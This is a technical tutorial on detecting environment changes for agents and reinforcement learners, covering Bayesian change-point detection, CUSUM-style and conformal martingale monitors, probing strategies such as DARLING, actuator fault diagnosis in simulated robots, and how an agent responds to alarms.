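Bayesian online change-point detection calculates the probability that the last change came one call ago, two calls ago, and so on. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, call the time since the last change the run length, r. The method needs a hazard H, the probability of a change at any step, and a prior distribution for the parameters of a new regime. It also uses π_r(x), the probability of the next outcome x given only the data from the current run. For the record service, with a uniform prior on the failure rate, the probability that the next call fails is (failures in the run + 1)/(r + 2).

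After each outcome xₜ, every run length r either grows by one or drops to zero:

P(rₜ = r + 1, x₁…xₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · π_r(xₜ) · (1 − H)

P(rₜ = 0, x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁…xₜ₋₁) · π_r(xₜ) · H, summed over all r.

Dividing by the total of all these values gives the probability of each run length.

Suppose the service has a long record of 10% failures, the hazard is 1 in 1,000, and the next five calls fail. The probability of five straight failures is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, under the old run, and 1/6 under a new regime with a uniform prior on the failure rate. The ratio is about 16,700. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 17 to 1 that the regime changed just before the first of these failures.

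The agent averages its forecasts over all run lengths, weighting each by its probability, so it re-estimates the success rate as it detects the change. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the run-length probabilities directly to choose actions. The exact calculation gets slower as the history grows, but Adams and MacKay drop improbable run lengths, so the average computation per step depends on the typical length of a regime.

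The method depends heavily on its assumptions. *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) reports that outliers the model doesn't allow for cause many false detections, and proposes a version that limits their influence. An alarm rule such as "the probability of a recent change exceeds 95%" doesn't guarantee an ARL, because the accuracy of that probability depends on the hazard and the priors. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds explicit restarts to the method and proves limits on both false alarms and delay.

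### When the old regime is only roughly known

Suppose the engineer knows only that the record service fails at most 12% of the time. The failure rate may vary below that limit, and each call's chance of failure may depend on earlier calls. Shin and colleagues handle such cases with e-detectors. An e-detector is a non-negative number M, updated at every step, whose expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of steps taken, under every stopping rule and every old regime the engineer allows. The gambler's capital T is an example. As with T, raising an alarm when M reaches 1,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000.

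For the record service, the monitor can multiply the capital by 0.4/0.12 ≈ 3.33 after a failure and by 0.6/0.88 ≈ 0.68 after a success. This bet is fair if the failure rate is exactly 12% and loses on average if the rate is lower. The recursion is the same as for Shiryaev-Roberts. After the success rate falls to 60%, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.252 per call, so the alarm takes about 27 calls instead of 22, a modest delay in exchange for not having to know the old rate exactly.

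Conformal test martingales need even less information. The monitor gives each observation a score, such as the size of the prediction error, and computes a conformal p-value, which is the fraction of scores so far that are below the new one, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data. The monitor bets against this by updating its capital after each observation. For example, it can multiply the capital by 0.5 + p, where p is the new p-value, so that the capital grows when new scores are unusually high. If there is no change, the capital is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value, and the probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c.

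In the record service, a failure scores 1 and a success 0. After a long record of 10% failures, each new failure has a p-value between 0.9 and 1 and multiplies the capital by 1.4 to 1.5, compared with 4 under the better choice of multipliers in CUSUM. With this bet, the natural logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.094 per call on average after the change, so a thousandfold increase takes about 74 calls. A better bet would make the capital grow faster.

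A bet that starts with the first observation has the same weakness as the slow Bayesian learner. In simulations without a change, the typical capital after a million steps was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ of its starting value, and it would have to recover from that loss before the monitor could raise an alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore turn the capital into CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts statistics, which measure growth since each earlier step.

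Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that even this can be slow. In one of their examples, the delay grows at least as fast as the square root of the target ARL, while the best possible delay grows only with its logarithm. Their method starts a new mixture of bets at every step and learns a suitable score from the data. Its delay approaches that of CUSUM, ln γ/D(f₁‖f₀), without knowledge of either regime. The result applies when the old regime lasts long enough for the monitor to learn what normal data look like. If a change comes early, data from the new regime soon outnumber the old data, and the ranks look normal again.

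The same methods can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, instead of controlling the average time until one. This suits an alarm that shuts down a factory, but the detection delay then increases with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### What to feed the detector

A detector can find only those changes that affect the numbers it receives. Four kinds of number are common.

| Signal | Changes it can reveal | Changes it can miss |
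|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The agent's model has become less accurate | Changes that leave the average error the same |
| Reward | The agent's results have become better or worse | Changes that the agent compensates for, or that ordinary variation hides |
| Transitions between states | Actions lead to different states than before | Changes in reward, and changes in states the agent rarely visits |
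| Robustness values | A safety margin is shrinking | Changes that a good controller absorbs, as in the cart-and-pole tests |

Suppose the record service used to fail at random on 10% of calls and now always fails for the same 10% of customers. The average prediction error is unchanged, but retries no longer work. A separate count of failed retries would reveal the change.

Even small differences in the score can change the detection delay considerably. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), the median delay of their CUSUM was 68 wines when the score was the signed error and 221 when it was the absolute error. With another model, the delay for the absolute error was 721 wines. A score that ignored the quality ratings and measured only each wine's distance from the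 nearest training example had a delay of 29, but it would raise an alarm just as quickly for unfamiliar wines that the model rated correctly.

Using both types of score can help find the cause of a change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs one martingale on the inputs alone and another on prediction errors, which it reweights to allow for moderate changes in the inputs. In the paper's example, a model predicts sepsis. If younger patients arrive and the model still works for them, the second martingale adapts and raises no alarm. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the errors change but the inputs do not, which suggests that the relation between symptoms and disease has changed.

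Reward is easy to record but noisy. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) changed the goal of two cooperating agents after 20,000 training episodes. A detector applied to each episode's raw reward detected the change in only one of three runs, 18,424 episodes late. When applied to a moving average of the reward, the same detector raised an alarm an average of 104 episodes after the change. But it had already raised about 298 false alarms, or one every 67 episodes, so an alarm would probably have come about as soon without any change. Their own method, which measures how sharply the moving average varies, took 251 episodes and raised about 11 false alarms before the change, or one about every 1,900 episodes. Its alarm after the change is therefore much better evidence of detection, though the result comes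 from three runs.

### Small drifts, clustered failures and many tools

If the record service's success rate slips from 90% to 89%, the divergence is only 0.00054 per call, and even a CUSUM designed for exactly this change would need about 12,800 calls to detect it. A change this small doesn't matter to a plan that needs only a 75% success rate. The sum in the CUSUM designed for a fall to 60% starts to drift upwards only when the success rate is below about 77%, so the CUSUM doesn't respond to a slow decline until the decline begins to matter for the plan.

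A detector that compares recent data with slightly older data can miss a gradual change, because both samples change together. Conformal ranks have a similar problem. In some of the wine tests, the capital stopped growing after several hundred red wines because red wines no longer looked unusual. Comparing new data with a fixed sample from a period when the agent's model worked avoids this.

Dependent data cause false alarms. Suppose 10% of calls still fail, but each fault now lasts for two calls, so failures come in pairs. The CUSUM counts the second failure as independent evidence, and its ARL at a threshold of ln 1000 drops from about 8,900 calls to roughly 650. An e-detector that assumes a failure probability of at most 12% doesn't help, because after the first failure of a pair the next call is certain to fail. The engineer could count each fault once, or replace f₀ and f₁ with probabilities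 that depend on the previous outcome. Conformal methods also assume that the order of observations doesn't matter, so they may flag clustering itself as a change. Vovk and colleagues suggest processing observations in shuffled batches, which removes short-term patterns but makes the monitor wait for each batch.

Running many detectors multiplies the false alarms. If an agent calls 50 tools at every step and each has its own detector with an ARL of 1,000 steps, a false alarm occurs about once every 20 steps. Raising an alarm only when the average of the 50 e-detectors reaches 1,000 restores an overall ARL of at least 1,000 steps. If a single tool fails, its detector may then have to reach up to 50,000 instead of 1,000, which takes about ln 50/0.311 ≈ 13 more calls. The ARL guarantee holds even if several tools share a server and fail together, provided that each detector's bet is still fair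 given everything the monitor has observed so far.

### An agent that learns while the monitor watches

If the agent keeps learning, its prediction errors change even when the world does not. They usually shrink early in training, and a detector that responds to any change in the errors will report this as a change in the world. Learning can also hide a real change. Suppose the agent estimates the success rate with a running average that gives each new call a weight of 5%. About 14 calls after the fall from 90% to 60%, its estimate is already halfway to the new rate, so failures produce smaller prediction errors. A detector that monitors these errors may never reach its threshold, although the agent's plan still depends on the old rate.

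A frozen copy of the agent's model solves this problem. The monitor compares outcomes with the copy's predictions, and the agent replaces the copy only after an alarm or a planned update. The example CUSUM already works this way because its 90% is fixed.

A frozen copy can't show whether the learning itself has gone wrong. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that adjust to new data without being given the correct answers. The accuracy of such models sometimes collapses to almost zero without warning. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the changing model's average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error plus a tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance, however the model adapts.

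An error rate averaged since deployment responds slowly to a late change. If a model has had 10% errors for 1,000 steps and then has 40%, the average takes 200 steps to reach 15%, and allowing for statistical uncertainty adds further delay. When correct answers are unavailable, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty in place of its errors. The guarantee then holds only if that uncertainty still separates good predictions from bad ones well enough after the data have changed, which nobody can check without some correct answers.

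### Does a Bayesian learner need a separate monitor?

A learner that allows for change in its prior already detects changes as it updates its beliefs, so a separate monitor may seem redundant. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, show this exactly for a world in which the regime changes with probability p at each step. The correct new belief is a mixture of two others. One adds the new observation to all the old evidence. The other discards the old evidence and starts again from the prior and the new observation. The weight on starting again is

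γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = p/(1 − p),

where S is the probability of the observation under the original prior divided by its probability under the current belief. In the record service, with a uniform prior and p = 1/1,000, a first failure gives S = 0.5/0.1 = 5 and γ ≈ 0.005, so the agent hardly reacts. The weight grows as failures accumulate.

This approach needs no alarm threshold, re-estimates the rate immediately, and lets the agent weigh an uncertain change against the drawbacks of acting on it. Some Bayesian statisticians also object to separate checks in principle. *Rejoinder* (2008), a contribution to a debate about such checks, calls them a "quick-and-dirty shortcut to bypass model choice", implying that statisticians should compare explicit alternative models instead.

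Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, reply that nobody can list all the alternatives. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't help, because there is no sound way to say which data it predicts. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether the real data look similar. When they did this in their study of American voters, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters varied by state, which their first model had ruled out.

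Suppose that after a faulty data transfer, the record service always fails for 40% of customers and always works for the rest. A learner whose prior allows only for changes in a single success rate will quickly and correctly settle on 60%. It will then plan retries that can't succeed, or move every customer to the 75% service when only 40% of them need to move. A monitor that checks whether retries succeed as often as first attempts would detect the problem, but someone has to think of that check, and the alarm wouldn't identify the affected customers. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly criticizes such checks because they may give little guidance on how to build a better model.

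The change-aware prior is the better tool for changes that an engineer can describe in advance, and a second detector for the same success rate would add little. The monitor is more useful for testing the prior's assumptions, such as a single rate for all customers or independent retries. A language-model agent usually has no explicit prior to extend, so its monitor may have to detect the changes an engineer can describe as well as test assumptions like these.

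## Monitoring a reinforcement learner and probing for hidden changes

The detectors in the previous section take the stream of outcomes as given. But a reinforcement learner learns about an action only by taking it, so its choices determine which outcomes the monitor receives. As the learner improves, it takes inferior actions less often, and it may collect little or no data on a change in their outcomes. The designer therefore has to decide what the learner should do with old data when the world changes, and how often it should try neglected actions to check whether they still work as before.

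### Dynamic regret

Dynamic regret is the reward an agent misses by not always following the best policy for the current regime. Over T episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task, it is

Reg(T) = Σ (V\*ₜ − Vₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here V\*ₜ is the expected total reward of the best policy under the regime in force during episode t, and Vₜ is the expected total reward of the policy the agent used.

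Suppose the record service succeeds 90% of the time for the first 1,000 calls and 60% of the time for the next 1,000, while a second service succeeds 75% of the time throughout. An agent that always uses the record service can expect 900 + 600 = 1,500 successes. Always using the second service would also give 1,500, so the agent has lost nothing compared with the best single choice. But an agent that switched to the second service after the first 1,000 calls could expect 900 + 750 = 1,650 successes, so the first agent's dynamic regret is 150.

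The agent's average loss per episode stays constant if regret grows in proportion to T, and shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly.

### Forgetting, scheduled restarts and alarms

A learner can forget old data gradually, restart on a schedule, or restart when a detector raises an alarm.

| Method | What the designer must know in advance | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | How fast the environment changes, to set the window or discount | Steady drift with no clear moment of change |
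| Scheduled restarts | How often or how much the environment changes | Changes at known times, or changes too small to detect quickly |
| Restarts on an alarm | Tolerable false alarm rate | Rare, abrupt changes that are large enough to detect |

An agent can forget old observations by using a sliding window, which keeps only the last W, or by discounting, which shrinks the weight of every observation a little at each step. With a window of 100 calls, the agent's estimate for the record service reaches 75% about 50 calls after the fall to 60%. A window of 20 shortens this to about 10 calls, but a healthy service will then look worse than the 75% alternative about 1% of the time.

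Scheduled restarts involve a similar compromise. In an unchanging environment, a good learner typically has a regret of about √W after W steps. If it restarts every W steps, its total regret from relearning over T steps is about T/√W. After each change, it can also behave in an outdated way for up to W steps, which adds as much as LW for L regimes. The best choice of W makes the total proportional to L^(1/3)T^(2/3). A learner that restarts only when the regime changes has L periods of T/L steps, each with a regret of about √(T/L), for a total of √(LT). For 10 regimes in 50,000 steps, the regret is about 2,900 with scheduled restarts and 700 with restarts only at changes, ignoring constants and the detector's delays.

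Wei and Luo (2021) point out in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that, in most reinforcement learning problems, fixed windows, fixed discounts and periodic restarts had reached only the larger figure, even when L was known. These methods discard useful data when the environment isn't changing.

If the environment drifts gradually but by at least some fixed amount at every step, the agent's information is always somewhat outdated, and regret grows in proportion to T whatever the method. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, note that regret can grow more slowly than T only if the drift slows down quickly enough. Forgetting old data can still keep the loss per step small, and it doesn't rely on detecting a distinct change. But the forgetting window has to match the speed of the drift,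 which the designer may not know.

### The rise and fall of MASTER

Wei and Luo's MASTER was for years the leading method that didn't require knowing the number or size of the changes. It runs several copies of an ordinary learner, scheduled at random for different durations. At any moment, only the copy with the shortest duration acts and learns, while the others pause. Short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and long copies are meant to detect small changes, which take more data.

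Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the reward the best policy could earn. MASTER restarts if a copy's average reward is far above the lowest recent estimate, which suggests the world has improved. It also restarts if the average reward falls far below the estimates, which suggests the world has got worse. Wei and Luo concluded that MASTER's regret was of the best possible order in most of the settings they studied.

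The trouble is the word "far". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. But for the first test to raise an alarm in a run of T steps, the gap has to be at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T.

For a million steps, this is 15.6. The second test needs a third of that, 5.2, which is also impossible. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved in 2024 that a run must last at least 1.24 billion steps before both tests can work. For a two-armed bandit, which has one state and two actions, such as choosing between two services, the minimum is 143 billion. For runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, MASTER's theoretical upper bound on regret is also higher than the regret of an agent that earns nothing.

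Without working tests, MASTER effectively restarts at random times. In the 2024 simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, learners that restarted when an ordinary change detector fired consistently beat both MASTER and other learners that restarted at random.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) identify an error in MASTER's proof. At the start of each block of steps, MASTER randomly schedules when its copies will run. The proof needs the probability that a copy starts at a certain step, given that no restart has yet ended the block. Whether a restart has happened depends partly on that random schedule, but the proof ignores this dependence and uses the original probability. They know of no way to repair the proof, so the regret guarantee currently has no valid proof.

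They also calculated that in the tabular setting, where the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, MASTER's tests would need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before they could raise an alarm. At a million episodes per second, that would take more than 440,000 years. A formula for how regret grows in the long run is therefore of little use in judging a practical monitor unless someone also checks that its alarm can go off within the planned run.

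### One detector for each state and action

A more direct approach is to test the environment's probabilities. R-BOCPD-UCRL2, the method in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, keeps a separate Bayesian detector for each state-action pair. Whenever the agent takes that action in that state, the detector receives the next state.

The detector is a version of the Bayesian method from the previous section, which assigns a weight to every possible starting time for the current regime. It raises an alarm when a later starting time has a higher weight than the time of the last restart. The agent then discards its data for all pairs and starts learning again with UCRL2, a method that favours actions whose value is still uncertain.

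In synthetic environments with random change points, R-BOCPD-UCRL2 earned nearly as much reward as a version of UCRL2 that was given the time of every change, and it did better than UCRL2 with sliding windows or scheduled restarts. But each detector receives data only when the agent visits its state-action pair. UCRL2 explores less as its uncertainty shrinks, so a change in an action it has learned to avoid may go unnoticed for a long time.

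This does no immediate harm if the avoided action has become worse, but the agent misses out if the action has improved, as when the operator repairs the record service after the agent has moved to the alternative.

### DARLING

DARLING (Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning) fills this gap with probing. Like MASTER, it wraps around an ordinary learner and doesn't need to know how often the environment changes. It works as follows:

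1. In most episodes, the base learner acts and learns as usual.
2. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a probing episode, in which it chooses every action uniformly at random. It does not pass the resulting data to the base learner.
3. For each state s, action a and step h that occurs in a probing episode, it adds the reward to a history for that combination. For each possible next state, it also adds a 1 to a separate history if that state followed, and a 0 if not.
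4. It applies a change detector to every history it has just updated. Gerogiannis and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio test from the previous section, in a form that also estimates the old average.
5. If any detector raises an alarm, DARLING resets the base learner at the end of the episode, clears all the histories and sets a new probing rate.

With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 800 reward histories and 16,000 transition histories. That is a lot to track, but separate histories can reveal changes that don't show up in total reward. In a second test by Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, the landmarks that the agents had to find changed colour, but the agents' total reward hardly moved. A detector on the raw reward caught the change in only one of three runs, and it did so 4,178 episodes late.

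Separating probing from learning preserves the base learner's own guarantees, because its input excludes the random actions. It also keeps the detectors' data independent of the learner's current estimates, so ordinary learning can't mask a change or be mistaken for one.

For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N changes in T episodes, DARLING's regret is at most of order √(SAH³NT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has regret of at least that order in some environment. If the number of changes stays the same, quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles the bound. If changes occur at a constant rate, N grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound.

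The upper bound depends on two main assumptions, separation and reachability. Separation requires each regime to last long enough for the detectors to learn what is normal and then notice the next change. Reachability requires random actions to reach every state at every step with probability at least p. In a combination lock, for example, each wrong action ends the attempt, so random actions almost never reach the last state.

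These assumptions can require a regime to last a very long time. Collecting n samples of one combination takes roughly An/(pα) episodes, where A is the number of actions and α is the fraction of episodes used for probing. With 4 actions, p = 1% and one probing episode in ten, collecting 50 samples takes about 200,000 episodes, and the guarantee applies only if the regime lasts longer than that.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING in ten environments over 50,000 episodes each. Five were tabular, including grids of rooms and a combination lock. In the other five, rewards and transitions were linear functions of known features. Such environments may have infinitely many states, so DARLING first uses random episodes to find a small set of frequently visited combinations that together reveal any change, and then probes only those. In the hardest setting, the environment changed up to 659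 times on average, or about once every 76 episodes.

DARLING earned the highest cumulative reward in every setting with abrupt changes, although almost all the experiments violated its assumptions. It also did well under gradual drift, and in the tabular environments it beat the best competitor that had advance knowledge of the drift. In those environments it took 0.83 milliseconds per episode, less than MASTER took.

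It is less clear how much of this success came from detecting changes. The experiments used the probing rate from the theory, which for the kth period between restarts is

α = √(kSAH) / (2√T (ln T)²).

In a problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this gives one probing episode in about 1,850 at first, or 27 in a run of 50,000 episodes. That provides about seven samples of each action in the starting state. With the threshold used in the experiments, the detector needs at least 14 samples to raise an alarm, even if an action that never worked now always works. DARLING would therefore probably raise no alarm in a problem of this size. Its base learners also differed from those of the competing methods, so cumulative reward doesn't separate the effect of a better learner from that of detection. A designer who adopts DARLING should keep the separate probing episodes, but calculate the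 probing rate from the length of the run and the changes it needs to detect.

### Concentrating on the suspicious tool

DARLING chooses its probing actions at random, even when earlier results suggest a change. Active quickest change detection instead uses each result to decide what to observe next. In *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021) studied systems with many sensors, where only a few would register a change and only some can be read at each step. They derived a lower limit on the detection delay and a method that balances checking all the sensors against returning to the informative ones. According to *FAST* (2026), many later methods also treat the choice of what to observe as a bandit problem.

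A monitor can detect a change sooner if it uses earlier results to choose which tool to test next. Suppose an agent has ten tools, each with a success rate of 90%, and a monitor can test one tool per step. One tool's rate then falls to 60%. If the monitor runs a CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1000 for each tool and tests the tools in rotation, it needs about 21 tests of the faulty tool, which take about 210 steps. If it instead keeps testing the same tool while that tool's sum is above zero and moves on when the sum returns to zero, then by a rough calculation the average delay falls to about 65 steps, and false alarms are no more frequent.

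In *Learning Where to Look*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) developed two more refined rules based on the upper confidence bound, a bandit method that prefers options that look promising or that it has rarely tried. The change may affect any subset of the data streams. As the designer makes false alarms rarer, the ratio of the detection delay to the smallest possible delay approaches 1. This result assumes the designer knows the old and new distributions, but Huang and colleagues also extended the approach to unknown distributions in which at least one stream's average shifts.

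These rules assume the monitor can observe any stream at any time. A monitor that can only read the agent's log would need the agent to make the test calls.

### Why some changes leave no evidence

A passive monitor receives only the data that the agent's current policy produces. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the traces if nothing has changed, and P₁ their distribution after the change. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* defines a change as dormant under the current policy if P₀ = P₁ for traces of every length until the agent learns its next task.

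An alarm can depend only on the trace and any random numbers the monitor generates. If the traces have the same distribution with and without the change, so do the alarms. A monitor with a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a given week therefore has the same 2% chance of raising an alarm in a week with a dormant change, whatever statistical test it uses.

Few changes are completely dormant, but many are nearly so. If the agent calls a tool once every 1,000 steps, a detection delay of 21 calls lasts 21,000 steps. The language-model agents that stopped looking things up early in a task also made changes harder to detect, because they made fewer calls.

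A dormant fault does no harm while the agent keeps doing the same task in the same way, but becomes harmful when a new task needs the failed part. A robot may carry boxes for weeks without using one of its joints, and detect only when it has to climb stairs that the joint has lost most of its strength.

### Finding a fault before a task needs it

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* describes a method for this situation and tests it on simulated robots. One actuator, the motor that drives a joint, loses part of its effectiveness, but the robot's current task doesn't use that actuator. Before learning its next task, the robot can run a few probes to find the fault and a few more to measure it. Each probe is a prepared sequence of movements that exercises one actuator.

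The method predicts how the robot would respond to the probe if it were healthy, and how it would respond if the actuator had a fault of known severity. It then scores how far the actual response departs from the healthy prediction in the direction a fault would cause. The score falls into one of several categories, and earlier calibration runs give the probability of each category with and without a fault. Bayes' rule then uses the category to update the probability of each possible fault location, including "no fault".

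The method next runs the probe that is expected to reduce the risk to future tasks the most, relative to the resources it uses. It can therefore probe an actuator that most future tasks need before one that is slightly more suspect but rarely matters.

The method estimates severity separately, from the exact size of the response. If the calibration fault left the actuator with 35% of its effectiveness, a response as large as in calibration suggests that 35% remains, while a response half as large suggests about 67%. This estimate never affects the probabilities for the fault's location, the choice of probes during the search or the decision to stop searching, so a poor model of severity can't lead the search to the wrong joint.

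On average, the method detected 75.6% of faults, compared with 59.5% for the next best method, which also chose probes by their expected reduction in risk. It took an average of 14.9 steps, compared with 17.0 for the fastest competitor. These averages match the results for four of the six robots in the main experiment. Across all six, the detection rates are 69.8% and 60.2%. The table also lists the number of actuators in the standard version of each robot.

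| Robot | Actuators | Faults detected | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 3 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 6 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 8 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 17 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

The method's overall lead comes from HalfCheetah and Ant. On the Humanoid, it missed five faults in six, and three competitors did better. A likely reason for the low rates there is that a few probes can't cover 17 actuators. In a separate test, the method detected 19.8% of faults with two probes and 47.5% with four. The detection rates come only from trials with a fault, so they don't show how often each method would raise a false alarm.

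The method also relies on a lot of prior knowledge. It assumes that at most one actuator has changed, and it needs a suitable probe and a predicted response for each actuator. For mild faults, its advantage largely disappeared because the responses were hard to distinguish from noise.

### When the evidence is too weak to act on

After measuring the fault, the robot adjusts its control policy to compensate, for instance by sending a stronger command to a weak motor. For each possible task, it also calculates a certificate, which is a lower limit on the expected reward. If this limit is below the required level, the robot abstains and uses a fallback policy. A certificate violation occurs when the actual reward is lower than the certified limit.

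A gate lets a response influence the severity estimate only if the response's category is more probable with a fault in the actuator than without one. Without the gate, random variation in a healthy actuator's response could produce a confident estimate of a fault that isn't there.

The study tested the gate on two other simulated systems, a walking robot and a racing car, with fault severities not included in the calibration data. The gate reduced the average error in estimated effectiveness from 0.27 to 0.22 and certificate violations from 29.3% to 26.7%, but abstentions rose from 15.3% to 63.7%. The reduction in violations is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it may be partly due to chance, but the increase in abstentions is far too large to be explained by chance.

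This looks like a poor trade-off unless a failed deployment does much more harm than using the fallback. Even with the gate, more than a quarter of the certificates were wrong. A tool-calling agent would be doing something equivalent if it avoided the record service for most tasks because a few test calls had been inconclusive.

### Setting a probing budget

Each probe gives up some immediate performance, but a change goes undetected for longer when probes are rare. Suppose the agent has moved to the service that succeeds 75% of the time, while the record service succeeds only 60% of the time. The operator will restore the record service to 90%, on average after 10,000 calls. The agent sends a fraction α of its calls to the record service as probes.

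- Until the repair, each probe causes 0.15 additional failures on average, because it uses a 60% service instead of a 75% one. Over 10,000 calls, that makes 1,500α failures.
- After the repair, a CUSUM for the improvement, with a threshold of ln 1000, needs about 30 probes to detect it, which takes 30/α calls. During this time, each ordinary call causes 0.15 avoidable failures, because it uses a 75% service instead of a 90% one. This adds about 4.5/α failures.

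The sum 1,500α + 4.5/α is smallest when the two parts are equal, at α = √(4.5/1,500) ≈ 5.5%.

| Fraction of calls used as probes | Failures from probing | Failures from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 450 | 465 |
| 5.5% | 82 | 82 | 164 |
| 20% | 300 | 23 | 323 |

The agent should therefore probe about once every 18 calls, and it will detect the repair after about 550 calls. An agent that never probes would have about 1,500 avoidable failures in every 10,000 calls after the repair.

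In general, if each probe causes a loss c, each step of delay causes a loss d, detection takes n probes, and a change occurs once every M steps on average, the best fraction of steps to probe is √(nd/(cM)). DARLING's probing rate has a similar square-root form because it also balances the losses from probing and delay. The designer doesn't need to know M precisely, because probing at twice or half the best rate raises the total loss by only about 25%.

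The calculation assumes a fixed probing rate. An agent can do better by probing more often when recent probes look promising, as in the example with ten tools. If the agent rarely needs a part, such as a backup tool or an unused joint, a delay in detecting a change does no harm until a task requires that part. It may then be most efficient to test the part just before the task starts, provided there is still time to repair it or choose another plan if the test fails.

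## From an alarm to a new plan

An alarm indicates that something isn't as the agent expected, but not what the agent should do about it. Possible responses range from retrying a tool call to having a safety system take control from the agent. Too weak a response lets the agent repeat its failures, while too strong a response to a false alarm discards a good plan or a well-tested model.

### Seven responses and the evidence for each

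The table runs from the cheapest response to the most expensive.

| Response | What changes | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-observe | Nothing yet | One surprising reading |
| Retry | Nothing yet | An isolated failure of an action that usually works |
| Repair the plan | A few steps | The state is not as expected, but most of the plan is still usable |
| Re-plan with the old model | The whole plan | The plan no longer leads to the goal, but the model still predicts well |
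| Revise the model and re-plan | Model and plan | Repeated prediction errors of the same kind |
| Restart learning | Everything learned | Errors in many predictions that no small revision explains |
| Hand over to a verified fallback | Who is in control | The next mistake could do serious harm, and no model is trustworthy |

An agent doesn't have to try the options on the list in order. A car that may be unable to stop should hand over control at once, while an agent that looks up customer records can make a few more calls first.

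The agent should check its estimate of the success rate against calls made after the alarm, because the data that triggered the alarm tend to exaggerate the problem. A detector raises an alarm when failures have been unusually frequent, whether or not the regime has changed. In the CUSUM run described earlier, 7 of the 13 calls after the change had failed by the time of the alarm. That suggests a success rate of 46%, although the true rate was 60%. After a false alarm, the same calculation would make a healthy service look bad.

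Retries can keep a plan workable even after a real change. If the agent allows three independent attempts per record, each lookup succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% at the new 40% failure rate. A plan that needs five records then works 72% of the time instead of 8%. However, the trace has to include every attempt. A monitor that receives only the final result of each lookup would record 6.4% failures, which is below the 10% expected for single calls, and would probably raise no alarm.

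*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes a rule for when to stop retrying. The agent labels each of its actions "functional", "suspect" once it starts to fail, or "deprecated" after repeated failures. The paper's example is a Mars rover that fails to reach a waypoint. After an isolated failure, the rover tries again. If the movement action is deprecated, a planner looks for a replacement, such as another route. If the replacement takes too much time or energy, the rover learns a new description of the action. The paper doesn't test this design. The record service always has occasional failures, so a detector such as CUSUM would have to determine when they count as "repeated".

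In the worst case, repairing a plan is as hard as planning from scratch, according to a proof by Nebel and Koehler cited in *Execution Monitoring*, a survey of the field by Fritz (2005). Repair can be harder if it must preserve as much of the old plan as possible. In practice, repair is often faster. One system repaired block-stacking plans 30% to 98% faster than it could make new ones, although Nebel and Koehler objected that these problems were unusually easy. Repair can also keep a plan stable, which helps if other people have already arranged their work around it.

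### Why the same model gives the same plan

Plan repair and re-planning both rely on the agent's model, so an error in the model can reappear in the new plan. Fritz describes a soccer robot whose kicking device failed when a fuse blew. The robot was in a good position to score by kicking the ball or pushing it into the goal. According to its model, kicking was better. It tried to kick, noticed that the ball was still there, and re-planned, but it chose to kick again.

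A planner computes a plan from a goal, a model and the current state. The failed kick changed none of these, so the planner returned the same plan. Similarly, an agent that still believes the record service succeeds 90% of the time will choose it over the 75% alternative however often it re-plans. The failed language-model agents described earlier also often made a new plan but kept the belief behind the old one.

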